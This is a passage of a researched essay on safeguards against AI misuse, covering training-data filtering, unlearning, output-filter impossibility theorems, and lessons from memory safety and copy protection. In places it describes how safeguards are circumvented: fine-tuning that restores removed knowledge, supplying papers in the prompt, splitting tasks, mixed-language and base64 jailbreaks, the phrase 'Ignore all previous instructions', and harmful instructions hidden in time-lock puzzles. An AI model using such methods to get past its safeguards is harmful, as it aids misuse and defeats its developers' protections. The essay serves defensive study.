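Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computing power used to train the model. But a filter strict enough to catch more dangerous text also discards more useful text, and O'Brien and colleagues preferred to discard too much. For the main part of training, they skipped the classifier and removed every document that the keyword search had flagged, about 8 percent of the total. They used the full filter only for the last part of training in one version of the model, where they replaced the removed documents with harmless scientific ones. Every model, filtered or not, had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens.

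To measure the effect, the researchers used multiple-choice questions that experts had written as a harmless proxy for knowledge about biological weapons. Always picking the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46 percent, when random guessing should give 25 percent. So the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder test in which the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others. On the harder test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores showed no measurable drop on tests of unrelated knowledge, common sense and reading.

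### Teaching a filtered model what it missed

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subject. The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within several hundred. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid the safeguards the researchers had added to other models after training.

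This is a large improvement, but the earlier standard was low. The attack took 17 hours on two specialised chips and used about 0.06 percent as much text as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect attackers to struggle most with finding good data, since the harmless documents and test questions used in such research cost more than $200,000 to produce. But an attacker would not need the test questions and could share the documents with others.

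The amount of retraining needed also depends on what counts as recovering an ability. The largest filtered model that Glarou and Jaggi attacked caught up with an unfiltered one at predicting medical text after retraining on about 100,000 tokens, roughly a three-thousandth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. The two studies differed in their subjects and models, and also in their tests. A model can probably learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers, which help it predict the next word, much faster than it can learn thousands of separate facts.

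An attacker may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone who had read the summary of a particular scientific paper. When they put the summary in the prompt, the filtered models did well. A person with a downloaded copy could get a similar result by connecting it to a search engine. The researchers reply that someone who can find the information this way could also read it without the model, so the model would provide little extra help. This is a good answer when the model only repeats a passage, but it is less convincing when a more capable model finds twenty papers, explains them to a beginner and works out why an experiment failed.

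A second safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a model so that harmful text no longer produces the internal signals it used to. This made the models worse at using the supplied passages. Combining it with filtering protected better against several attacks, but none of the models withstood fine-tuning together with supplied passages. The researchers also tried to teach the models false information about biological threats, but this gave no clear benefit over filtering alone. It often raised the models' scores on the tests of dangerous knowledge, perhaps because even false biology made them more familiar with the subject.

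### Does filtering work in larger models?

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied how the effect of filtering changes with model size, though their largest model had 1.8 billion weights, fewer than the models in *Deep Ignorance*. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed single tokens instead of whole documents. A news report about the war in Syria, for example, may include a few sentences about a skin disease. A token filter can hide the medical words and keep the rest.

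In the largest model tested, token filtering reduced the ability to predict medical text as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 7,000. For document filtering the factor was about 30, and both factors grew with the size of the model. These factors describe the model before anyone tries to restore the ability, so they do not measure how much retraining that would take. As a share of the original training, the retraining needed fell as the models grew.

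Glarou and Jaggi also tested token filtering. After it, their largest model needed about twice as much medical text to recover as it did after document filtering. Rathi and Radford's results imply a factor of nearly nine for their largest model. Both studies therefore found that recovery takes more text after token filtering than after document filtering, but how much more is uncertain.

Filtering might also make a model harder to control, because a model without knowledge of a subject may not recognise the questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model with token filtering refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable rise in other refusals. The model with document filtering had trouble distinguishing medical questions from others.

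The evidence from AI companies is less encouraging. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data. The model's score on questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, with no significant loss on harmless tests, including chemistry and biology. They describe this as a 33 percent reduction because the model's lead over guessing, which would score 25 percent, shrank by a third. But the model scored so close to guessing before filtering that the result is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a strong model.

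OpenAI also filtered hazardous biological knowledge out of the training data for gpt-oss-120b, a far larger model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes that filter as ineffective, but notes that companies rarely disclose how much text they remove, which makes it hard to tell why some filters work and others don't. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the big companies could do this kind of research but are "incredibly secretive".

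Filtering could become less effective as models become more capable. Rathi and Radford warn that a large enough model might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples a filter misses, or from material it finds through a search tool. O'Brien writes on the forum LessWrong that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, and that even aggressive filtering "won't hold up as model capabilities improve".

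### Unlearning and removable knowledge

The simplest way to make a trained model unlearn a subject is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the unwanted text so that the model gets worse at predicting it. Another method, RMU, trains the model to produce essentially random internal signals when it processes the unwanted subject, while keeping its signals for other text the same. Tamirisa and colleagues largely reversed the effect of RMU by fine-tuning.

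Both methods take much less compute than filtering because they do not require training a new model, but they also tend to be shallower. O'Brien and colleagues cite research finding that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" of new behaviour around abilities that remain. Rathi and Radford's results fit this. Before any attack, their largest model predicted medical text much worse after RMU than after filtering. But the RMU model regained the ability more easily. The model with token filtering needed 13 times as many tokens to recover, and the one with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many.

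Developers can also try to store dangerous knowledge in a part of the model that they can delete. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method called GRAM, which AE Studio developed with Anthropic. GRAM adds a separate module to the network for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a text about virology, only the virology module can change, so the knowledge collects there. The developer can later delete the module from a public version and keep it in a version for a vetted laboratory.

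The researchers tested GRAM with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language. One training run produced a model with 16 possible configurations, since each module could be kept or deleted. In models of up to 5 billion weights, deleting a module removed the ability about as well as filtering did, and the ability was about as hard to restore by retraining. But the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text, not how well they did real tasks. Anthropic has not used the method in any of its products.

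*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a similar method that addresses mislabelled documents. If a filter misses a dangerous document, the whole model can learn from it. With this method, knowledge from a missed document still tends to collect in the removable part, and less of it leaked into the rest of the network in larger models.

### Separable and inseparable abilities

Filtering works best when a subject consists of precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. For example, documents on other subjects are unlikely to teach a model which mutations helped a particular virus spread between mammals. The line between what to keep and what to remove can be even clearer for specialised models. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tests Evo2-7B, a model of genetic sequences. Its developers left viruses that infect animals, plants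 and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus out of the training data.

Removing a subject from a model usually makes it worse at related subjects too. Glarou and Jaggi filtered out medical documents and measured how much a model's error rose on different kinds of question. In their largest model, the error rose by 1.27 on medical questions, 0.44 on biology questions and only 0.03 on general ones. A developer who removed enough virology to stop a model from helping someone make a weapon would probably also make it less useful to people who develop vaccines.

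General tendencies are much harder to filter out. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier attempts to make models safer by removing toxic text. The resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. Writing an insult takes no specialist knowledge, and a model can build one from words it has learned in harmless texts. The researchers suggest that filtering can keep a model from acquiring precise knowledge but not from adopting a tendency such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests.

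Hacking ability is difficult to separate for another reason. To repair a flaw in a program, a security engineer reads the code, notices a mistake and finds an input that triggers it, and may even write an exploit to show that the flaw is serious. An attacker does the same work, but then breaks into a computer instead of publishing a repair. A developer could remove documents about cybersecurity, as GRAM's cybersecurity module makes possible, but defenders would lose help too. A strong programming model might also work out much of the missing material from what it learned about how programs behave and fail.

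*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists how to separate offensive from defensive hacking as an open question. Anthropic, discussing GRAM and filtering, says that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. This limitation is serious because downloadable models have advanced further in hacking than in any other dangerous ability.

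### Harm that depends on what a model cannot see

Sometimes a harmful request and a harmless one are identical. In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property*, published on AI Snake Oil, that safety depends mostly on where and how people use a model. They give the example of a phishing email that, like thousands of honest emails, tells an employee about an urgent deadline and asks them to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model isn't given, so a model that refused to write any phishing email would also have to refuse to write honest emails like it.

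They make a similar argument about biology. Most of the questions raised by the practical work behind an attack are about bioengineering in general, so a model that was certain never to help a bioterrorist would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering. Disinformation does not require false statements. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false information did. A propagandist can ask a model for an accurate summary of a real news story, then add the misleading context. A user can also divide a dangerous project into individually harmless questions and combine the answers.

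Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They first included intimate images made without consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person in the image agreed. Many developers refuse to generate any nude images, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a worthwhile trade, whereas refusing to write emails would not be. Whether a safeguard makes sense can therefore depend on how much users lose when innocent requests are refused, even if the model cannot distinguish those requests from harmful ones.

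Their argument is strongest for models that produce a single piece of text. An AI agent that carries out a whole fraud, from writing the email to building the fake login page, has most of the information they say a model lacks. But an attacker can still divide the work among several agents, lie about what the work is for, or remove the refusals from a downloaded copy of the model.

Howard's further reason for wanting the law to regulate uses of AI rather than models is that a model, he argues, is a mathematical function that turns some numbers into others, so developing one harms nobody until someone uses it. He compares a model to a computer or a pen, which is right about general skills like writing and programming. But he overlooks that a model also stores particular knowledge, which a pen does not. In this respect a model is more like a library, which can leave out a book and remain useful.

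### What theorems about filters prove

The filters a hosted service applies to prompts and answers, as opposed to training data, also have limits. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models no efficient filter of this kind can work.

The proofs use time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In a well-known example, the solution is

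s = x^(2^t) mod N

where N is the product of two large secret prime numbers and "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. Someone who knows the primes can find s by a shortcut. As far as anyone knows, everyone else has to square x, square the result, and continue for t rounds. Each round needs the result of the previous one, so extra computers do not help.

An attacker can hide such a puzzle in a normal-looking prompt. Language models choose their words partly with random numbers. If the attacker replaces these numbers with a puzzle that contains a harmful instruction, the prompt still reads like an innocent one. The target model extracts the puzzle, solves it and follows the instruction. A filter with much less time cannot solve the puzzle, so it cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

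| | Filter on prompts | Filter on outputs |
|---|---|---|
| What the theorem states | For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts that the filter cannot tell from the innocent ones | For every model, there exist a second, similarly fast model and a definition of harm under which its outputs are harmful, but the filter cannot tell them from the first model's outputs |
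| Limit on the filter | It runs significantly faster than the model | It may run longer than the model, but not long enough to break the cryptography |
| Unproved assumption | Time-lock puzzles exist | Time-lock puzzles exist |

Other theorems cover prompt filters that have more computing time than the model. These theorems require the model to cooperate with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key.

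Ball and colleagues prove that troublesome models exist, but not that any model in use is one of them, and they acknowledge that the models they construct behave in a contrived way. They say that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones, citing a 2016 attack on the Ethereum blockchain that took more than $60 million. The output theorem also applies only to harm that is hard to recognise, such as a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers, and not to harm that a filter can easily recognise, such as explicit instructions for making a known weapon.

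The results therefore rule out a general guarantee for filters that have no access to the model's internals. They do not establish how many real attacks such filters can stop, or whether a filter that uses the model's internal signals could do better. They also do not apply to a model that has never learned the dangerous material. Ball and colleagues conclude that judgment has to be part of the model itself, but in an open-weight model that judgment would have to resist tampering.

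### Is it enough to block the catastrophic uses?

A safe design could be worth having if it prevented the few uses that might kill a great many people, even if it did not prevent every fraud and insult. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, defends a modest version of this idea, arguing that safety measures sometimes belong in the model and sometimes in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

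Removing selected knowledge from a model is a fairly good answer to the comparison with a computer. Narayanan and Kapoor asked what it would take to be sure that a model could not help a bioterrorist. A developer can aim for less and remove only the knowledge that is most useful for causing a pandemic and least useful for anything else. Most doctors, teachers and programmers would never notice that it was missing, and the few scientists who need it could use a complete model through a hosted service. Rathi and Radford suggested a similar division for closed models and found that a developer could add the missing knowledge later without retraining from scratch.

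But most bad actors may be held back less by missing facts about dangerous viruses than by the difficulty of laboratory work. A model that helps a beginner keep cells alive gives the same advice whatever the cells are for. Filtering has done best on written questions about facts, which does not show that it would remove this practical help. A trial in which novices did laboratory work with either a filtered or an unfiltered model would be better evidence. Filtering also does nothing about an equally capable model that another developer releases unfiltered.

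Leaving out dangerous abilities partly works for biology. Filtering can probably reduce the number of people who get dangerous help from a given model, with little loss to most honest users. This would lower the risk of wide access, but nobody has shown that it would lower it enough to make a highly capable model safe to give to everyone. The approach mostly fails for hacking, because a hospital network's defenders need the same skill that an attacker could use to disable it. Preventing such an attack depends more on how many flaws the hospital's software contains than on what a model has learned.

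## What does the prevention of buffer overflows teach?

A buffer overflow is a program error in which data written past the end of its allotted memory overwrites what is stored next to it. For decades it was one of the main ways attackers broke into computers. Programmers can now avoid it almost completely by using languages that do not allow it. In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) argue that AI developers should learn from this history. The comparison works fairly well for a model hosted by its developer but much less well for a downloaded one, because memory safety protects a computer's owner from outsiders, while a safeguard against misuse has to restrain the person who owns the copy.

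### Twelve bytes in an eight-byte space

Computers store data in bytes, and one byte can hold one letter or digit. Suppose a program sets aside eight bytes for a user's name and keeps a door code in the next four. A user then enters the twelve-letter name ELIZABETHANN.

| | Eight bytes for the name | Next four bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Before | (empty) | 4071 |
| After | ELIZABET | HANN |

The last four letters have replaced the door code. C, a language used since the 1970s for operating systems and other basic software, does not prevent this. The programmer has to remember to check that the name fits in the space available. Williams-King and colleagues give a similar example, in which a program puts a 7 in the 101st place of a 100-place list and an unrelated number changes from 5 to 7.

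Elizabeth Ann caused this fault by accident, but an attacker can choose the extra bytes. A program's memory also holds information that determines what the program does next. An attacker who overwrites that information may be able to run their own commands on someone else's machine and copy or delete files without having an account there.

The danger became widely known after 2 November 1988, when Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself between computers. The internet then had just over 60,000 computers. Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991) recounts that the worm spread to thousands of machines and overloaded some of them until they stopped working. One of its targets was a program that answered questions about a computer's users. That program read a line of text with a standard C routine that did not check the line's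 length, so an overly long line could change what the program did next. The worm also guessed passwords and exploited a testing feature in mail software, so it could have spread even without the buffer overflow.

By about nine o'clock the next evening, programmers at Berkeley had published repairs for all the flaws the worm used to break in. But experienced programmers had known the routine was unsafe and used it anyway, and a forthcoming official standard for C included it. Spafford warned that new flaws of the same kind might appear as people forgot the incident.

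### Defences that left the flaw possible

Such flaws did keep appearing, and for many years engineers concentrated on making them harder to exploit. One defence puts a guard value, a number that the attacker should not know, between a buffer and the information that controls the program. An overflow that runs into the control information changes the guard value first, and the program shuts down when it detects the change. But an overflow can do damage without reaching the guard value, as the door code shows, and an attacker who learns the number can overwrite the guard value with the same number, so that the program detects no change.

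Another defence makes data memory non-executable, so the processor will not run anything stored there. This made it harder for attackers to supply their own instructions, but in 1997 a security researcher showed that they could instead make a program misuse instructions it already contained. Operating systems also began to randomise addresses, placing the parts of a program somewhere different each time it starts, so that attackers would not know where to find those instructions. However, an attacker can still locate the instructions by using a second flaw that reveals the contents of memory.

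These defences made attacks harder, and attackers now often have to combine several flaws where one used to be enough. But there were still plenty of new flaws. Williams-King and colleagues cite an estimate that professional software contains 15 to 50 bugs per thousand lines, which would be 6,000 to 20,000 in a program of 400,000 lines. NASA got a program of that size down to about four bugs, spending some $30 million a year. Few organisations could afford that, and an attacker may need only one bug. According to Williams-King and colleagues, memory errors still make up about 70 percent of reported vulnerabilities, though that figure comes largely from companies with a lot of code in C and its successor C++.

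### Languages that do not allow it

In a memory-safe language, the programmer does not have to remember to write the check. Python and Java compare each position with the size of the buffer while the program runs. If Elizabeth Ann enters twelve letters, the program either makes room for all of them or stops with an error, and the door code does not change. Rust, a newer language, does part of this checking before the program runs. Its compiler, the software that turns the programmer's text into a working program, catches many memory errors.

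Some low-level tasks, such as controlling hardware, require a programmer to step outside Rust's rules. The programmer must mark that part of the code as "unsafe", so reviewers know where to look. Doing something dangerous therefore takes extra effort in Rust, while in C the extra effort goes into safety, and a missing check leaves no trace.

Google's Android operating system is some of the best evidence that this works. Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019, 85 in 2022 (according to the security blog ThreatDown) and fewer than 50 by 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). ThreatDown also reports that their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76 to 24 percent over six years, and the latest figures, in *Rust in Android* (2025) by Google's Jeff Vander Stoep, put it below 20 percent for the first time. Because the number of memory flaws fell too, the drop in their share can't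 be explained just by other kinds of flaw becoming more common. Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in safer languages, without rewriting all its existing code.

Vander Stoep also compares how often memory-safety vulnerabilities occur in each language. Android contains about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines. Its C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 per million. One vulnerability is very little to base an estimate on, but even at the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval, Rust would have about 1.1 per million lines, roughly 900 times fewer than C and C++. A more serious weakness is that people have had much longer to find the flaws in the older code.

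The one flaw was a buffer overflow in an image-handling library, in code marked as unsafe, and Google fixed it before release. Android would have been protected anyway, because it surrounds certain buffers with memory that no program may use, so the overflow caused a crash instead of silently changing other data. Williams-King and colleagues write that no effective defence against memory errors has survived further scrutiny by attackers. That is too sweeping as a judgment of how useful such defences are in practice, since this one caught an overflow that the safer language had not prevented.

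Google's programmers also had selfish reasons to switch to Rust. Changes written in Rust spent about 25 percent less time in review than changes in C++, and the team withdrew medium-sized and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Many of the same people wrote in both languages, so differences in skill probably don't explain much of this. Tamper-resistant training, by contrast, has so far tended to make AI models less useful to honest users, by making them less knowledgeable or harder to adapt.

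### Proving that existing code is safe

An enormous amount of C code is still in use, and replacing it would take many years. An alternative is formal verification, in which someone writes a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property and a computer checks every step. A proof can cover every possible input, while a test covers only the inputs that somebody tries. There are about 18 billion billion possible eight-byte inputs, and a computer testing a million every second would need around 580,000 years to try them all.

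The difficulty with verification has been the labour it takes. Experts spent years verifying seL4, an operating system core with only about 8,700 lines of C. But the seL4 project reports that nobody has found the verified code departing from its specification since the team completed the proof in 2009.

AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are software that many other programs use. Anthropic worked with the verification company Theorem and started from a collection of automatic tests that Google runs on open-source software. Each test feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes.

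1. The researchers turned a test into a precise statement, that for every input under 64 megabytes the program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.
2. Claude wrote a proof of the statement for the compiled program, the version that a computer actually runs.
3. A small, trusted program checked the proof. If Claude had made a mistake in the reasoning, the checker would have rejected it.

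The project took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points in the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs run to about 180 million lines, and the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026) reports that Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs. Some were buffer overflows that years of testing had missed. The guarantees apply to programs that do one thing at a time on an idealised version of one kind of chip. They do not cover hardware faults or parts of a library that the tests never reach.

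A proof also depends on someone stating the right property. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a computer checked. To rely on the proof, people have to trust about 26,000 lines that describe what the software should do and how the processor behaves.

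*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example of how a description can go wrong. If 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) is 9 times 5, or 45. Researchers gave an AI system the false claim that it is 51 and asked it to translate the claim into formal language. The translation made x a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. In another study the paper cites, 89.5 percent of an AI agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics passed the automatic check, but only 60.5 percent meant the same as the original. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in stressing how much expertise verification still takes, but the examples support them.

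### AI safeguards as added defences

Williams-King and colleagues think AI developers are repeating the long contest between attackers and defenders over memory errors. Someone discovers a jailbreak, the developer trains the model to resist it, and someone discovers another. Attackers have the easier job, since bloggers can keep lists of working jailbreaks, while each new defence takes research and often fails against slightly different attacks.

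Language models are vulnerable partly because they lack a strict boundary between instructions and data. A company that builds a chatbot usually writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that users should not be able to change. The software adds the user's text to the end of this prompt and gives the model both together. If the user's text also contains an instruction, the model may follow that one instead. For 22 months, until July 2024, the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" could override the system prompts of OpenAI's leading models. Buffer overflows similarly let outside data take over a role that belongs to the program.

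Developers also add most safety training late, when a model can already understand requests in many forms. GPT-4o refused a question about tools for breaking into a car when the researchers asked it in English and when they asked it in Japanese. It answered when they asked in Japanese but requested a reply in English, perhaps because its safety training contained no examples that mixed the two. Another model answered a question written in base64, a standard way of encoding text, but its answer was mostly nonsense. An attacker who gets past a refusal therefore does not always get useful help.

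These examples are from 2024, and developers have presumably fixed many of them. Such fixes are expected in a contest of this kind and do not show that the models' safeguards have no other gaps.

Research on image recognition is a more direct warning about open-weight models. Someone who has an image recognition system's weights can calculate changes to a picture that are invisible to people but make the system mistake one object for another. Williams-King and colleagues report that about 9,000 papers on the subject produced no satisfactory lasting defence. They also cite Nicholas Carlini, a leading researcher in the field, who suggested that giving attackers the weights may have made the problem too hard to solve.

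Some researchers want developers to design AI for safety from the start, as the designers of memory-safe languages did. In one proposal, an AI system would have to prove that an action is harmless before taking it, and a simple program would check the proof. The people relying on the system would not need to understand how it thinks, and the check would work even if the system were far more intelligent than they are. In another proposal, the system would remain uncertain about what counts as harm, much like Russell's robot, and would not take any action whose estimated probability of harm was too high.

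### What would a "memory-safe" AI have to guarantee?

The rule for memory is short. If a buffer has n bytes, numbered from 0, then every time a program reads or writes byte i of that buffer,

0 ≤ i < n

In the earlier example n is 8, and the letter H would have gone into byte 8, which breaks the rule. A computer can check this with two comparisons. It does not need to know what the program is for or who is using it, so the same rule works for a game and a hospital database. (Full memory safety has further rules, such as not using memory after the program has given it up, but these also concern only what happens inside the computer.)

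A matching guarantee against misuse might be that a model will never give anyone significant help in causing serious harm, whatever they ask it and however they alter it. Nobody knows how to turn this into a rule that a computer can check.

| | Memory safety | Safety from misuse |
|---|---|---|
| What breaks the rule | Using memory outside the buffer | Giving significant help with serious harm |
| What a checker must know | The position and the size of the buffer | The person's intentions, skills and other resources, and what they will do next |
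| When the violation is visible | Immediately | Possibly months later, or never |
| What the attacker can change | The input | The input and, in a downloaded copy, the model |

The same answer may give uplift to a novice but not to an expert, and whether it leads to harm depends on what happens later. It may also be impossible to tell from the wording whether a text is harmful, as with a phishing email that reads like an honest one. Williams-King and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems people most care about involve things that are hard to formalise, such as human intentions.

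Programmers have this problem too, with bugs that don't involve memory. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with software that breaks an unwritten rule about how it should work. Suppose a bank's website lets customers see one another's accounts. The site doesn't crash or overflow a buffer, so an ordinary automatic test finds nothing wrong. Catching the bug requires knowing that customers should see only their own accounts. A bank can at least write that rule down, whereas rules about harm would have to cover almost everything that people use a general-purpose AI for.

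Estimating the probability of harm would avoid the need for an exact definition. But for misuse, the estimate would depend heavily on who is asking, and a model usually cannot check what users say about themselves. Assuming the worst about users would turn away a great many honest people, but bad actors could get help just by lying if the model accepted every claim.

Memory safety removed only a narrow class of errors, but that class caused most of the serious flaws. AI developers could likewise look for a narrow property that they can state precisely and that would prevent much of the worst misuse. For example, they could guarantee that a user's text never changes the system prompt, or use software outside the model to ensure that an agent can contact only computers on an approved list. A strict boundary between instructions and data would also be valuable, because it would keep text on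 a malicious web page from controlling someone's AI assistant. But it would not stop the assistant's own user from asking for attack code, since that request is a real instruction. No known property of this kind would prevent anywhere near as large a share of misuse as memory safety does of software flaws.

### Protecting an owner and restraining one

When a hospital installs a program written in Rust, the hospital and the programmer both want to keep intruders out. The hospital could replace the program with an unsafe one, but it has no reason to. In 1988, administrators all over the internet likewise wanted the repairs for the flaws that the worm had used. Memory safety only has to withstand people who can send data to a program, not the program's owner, who can change the program itself.

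A hosted AI model is like the hospital's program in that its developer owns the system and wants the safeguards, while a bad actor can only send it text. A better design could therefore do for hosted models some of what memory-safe languages did for software. But a bad actor who downloads a model owns that copy. They can change its weights, and a proof that the original model is safe would not apply to the changed copy. They can also run the model without any separate program meant to check its actions.

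Memory safety also doesn't make a program's purpose harmless. In 2021 criminals began using BlackCat, ransomware written in the memory-safe language Rust, to encrypt victims' files and demand payment. Rust protected BlackCat's developers from some programming mistakes, just as it protects other programmers. Aligned AI poses a similar problem if it works reliably for whoever controls it.

### Copy protection

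The software industry has also tried to restrain owners, and films and games are the longest-running example. In the 1990s, film studios encrypted DVDs so that only approved players could show them. But a player has to decrypt a film to show it, so anyone who bought a player and a disc had everything needed to unlock the film. In 1999 the Norwegian teenager Jon Lech Johansen and two anonymous collaborators published a program that removed the protection. People who could never have worked out the method themselves only had to download it.

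The designers of Blu-ray, which followed the DVD, expected this and made the keys replaceable. When hackers extracted a key, the studios could stop using it on new discs. Hackers began publishing keys within about a year of the first discs, and changing the keys could not protect films that people already had. Similarly, an AI developer who improves the safeguards in the next version of an open-weight model cannot add them to the copies of the last version that people already have.

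Copy protection has still been useful to the companies that use it. A game earns much of its money in the first weeks after release, so a lock that holds for a month or two can pay for itself. Laws against circumvention also discourage companies from selling tools that remove the protection, although the tools are still available on the internet. Most people now pay for films and music through streaming services, largely because these are convenient. Studios can tolerate some piracy because each illegal copy loses them at most one sale. Small frauds committed with AI are similar, since reducing the number of offenders helps even if many remain. But copy protection is a poor model for preventing a pandemic, because the few people who would go to the trouble of removing a safeguard are the ones who matter most.

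### Locked phones and consoles

Manufacturers have had more success when they controlled the hardware as well. Apple designed the iPhone to run only software it had approved. Within weeks of the phone's launch in 2007, owners found ways around this, which they called "jailbreaking", a word people later borrowed for AI. Apple fixed the flaws they used, and owners found new ones. In 2019 a researcher published a flaw that no update could fix, because it was in the permanent start-up code of several generations of iPhone. But Apple had already fixed it in newer models, and by the early 2020s jailbreaks for the latest phones had become rare. Microsoft's Xbox One, a games console released in 2013, went about a decade without a widely usable method for playing pirated games.

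In these devices, chips hold secret keys and check the software before running it. Updates fix many of the security flaws people find, and online services can block altered devices. Microsoft also gave hobbyists an official way to run their own programs on the Xbox One, which removed an innocent reason to attack it.

The weights of an open model have none of this protection. A developer could instead distribute encrypted weights that work only inside special chips. Users could then run the model privately and offline, which a hosted service does not allow. But if the chips also blocked changes to the model, hospitals and researchers could not freely adapt or study it, and would lose much of the value of open weights.

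Phone locks also restrict honest owners. Many wanted to repair their phones or install programs that Apple had not approved, and governments have sometimes taken their side. In 2010 the United States exempted phone jailbreaking from its law against circumventing digital locks. Since 2024, European Union rules have required Apple to let people install apps from other stores. A company that could lock everyone's AI would have much more power over its customers than a phone maker has, and Howard fears this kind of control.

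A single failure would also do more damage with locked chips than with locked phones. A jailbreak changes only one phone, so every other owner has to repeat it on their own device. But someone who extracted the weights from one AI chip could publish them, and nobody else would need to attack a chip.

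## Could a safe design become one that nobody would think of altering?

Phone makers and film studios need locks because some owners want to get past them. Hardly anyone removes the brakes from a car, although any mechanic could, because a car without brakes is no use to its owner. Perhaps AI developers could find a design whose safety people would leave alone for the same reason. This hope combines three claims:

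1. The design is simple enough for people to understand and check.
2. Safety is part of what makes the system work, so removing it breaks the system.
3. The profession regards building AI in any other way as absurd.

Each claim could be true without the others. A short program can be easy to understand and just as easy to alter, and engineers can share a custom that the design doesn't enforce. Nobody seems to have defended the whole proposal, but Stuart Russell has made similar claims about professional custom and about safety that is inseparable from the design.

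In his interview with Ford, where he compared safe AI to bridges, Russell wanted the definition of AI to require that people can switch a system off and correct it. He expects customers to insist on this too. A household robot that took account of a cat's nutritional value but not its sentimental value might cook the family cat for dinner, and he thinks one such incident would end the household robot industry. In 2020 he predicted that researchers would come round to his view without announcing that giving machines fixed objectives had been a mistake. Within a few years, they would say that they had always held that view and that the old idea was ridiculous.

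These arguments are mainly about accidents, in which the buyer of an unsafe system is one of its victims. The victims of misuse are usually other people, and a model without refusals is more useful to a bad actor than one with them. Russell's design also leaves open whose wishes a machine should serve, and his 2022 essay lists "the preferences of evil individuals" among the unsolved problems. A machine that served only its owner would help an owner who wanted to commit murder. One that gave everyone's preferences equal weight would refuse, but Russell has pointed out that it might also leave its owner to help people in greater need, so few customers would buy it, and those who did would have an obvious reason to alter it.

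### Is a powerful AI simple enough to check?

Security engineers have valued simplicity for half a century. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for designing protection into computers. One, economy of mechanism, is to keep the design as small and simple as possible. Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that ordinary use does not reveal security flaws. Someone will notice if a calculator program adds wrongly, but people may use a program that lets strangers read private files without ever noticing the flaw. Finding such flaws requires reading the program line by line, which is practical only if the program is short.

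The verified operating system core seL4 illustrates what simplicity makes possible. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone et al., 2009) reports that designing and writing it took 2.2 person-years. Proving it correct took about 20 person-years, including nine spent on tools and methods that later projects could reuse. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for every line of C. Early use of the code and work to adapt it to another kind of chip had revealed 16 defects before the final stage of the proof began in earnest, and that stage revealed another 144.

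The proof shows that the C code does what its specification describes. It assumes that the hardware works and that the compiler and a few other parts, including 600 lines of low-level code, are correct.

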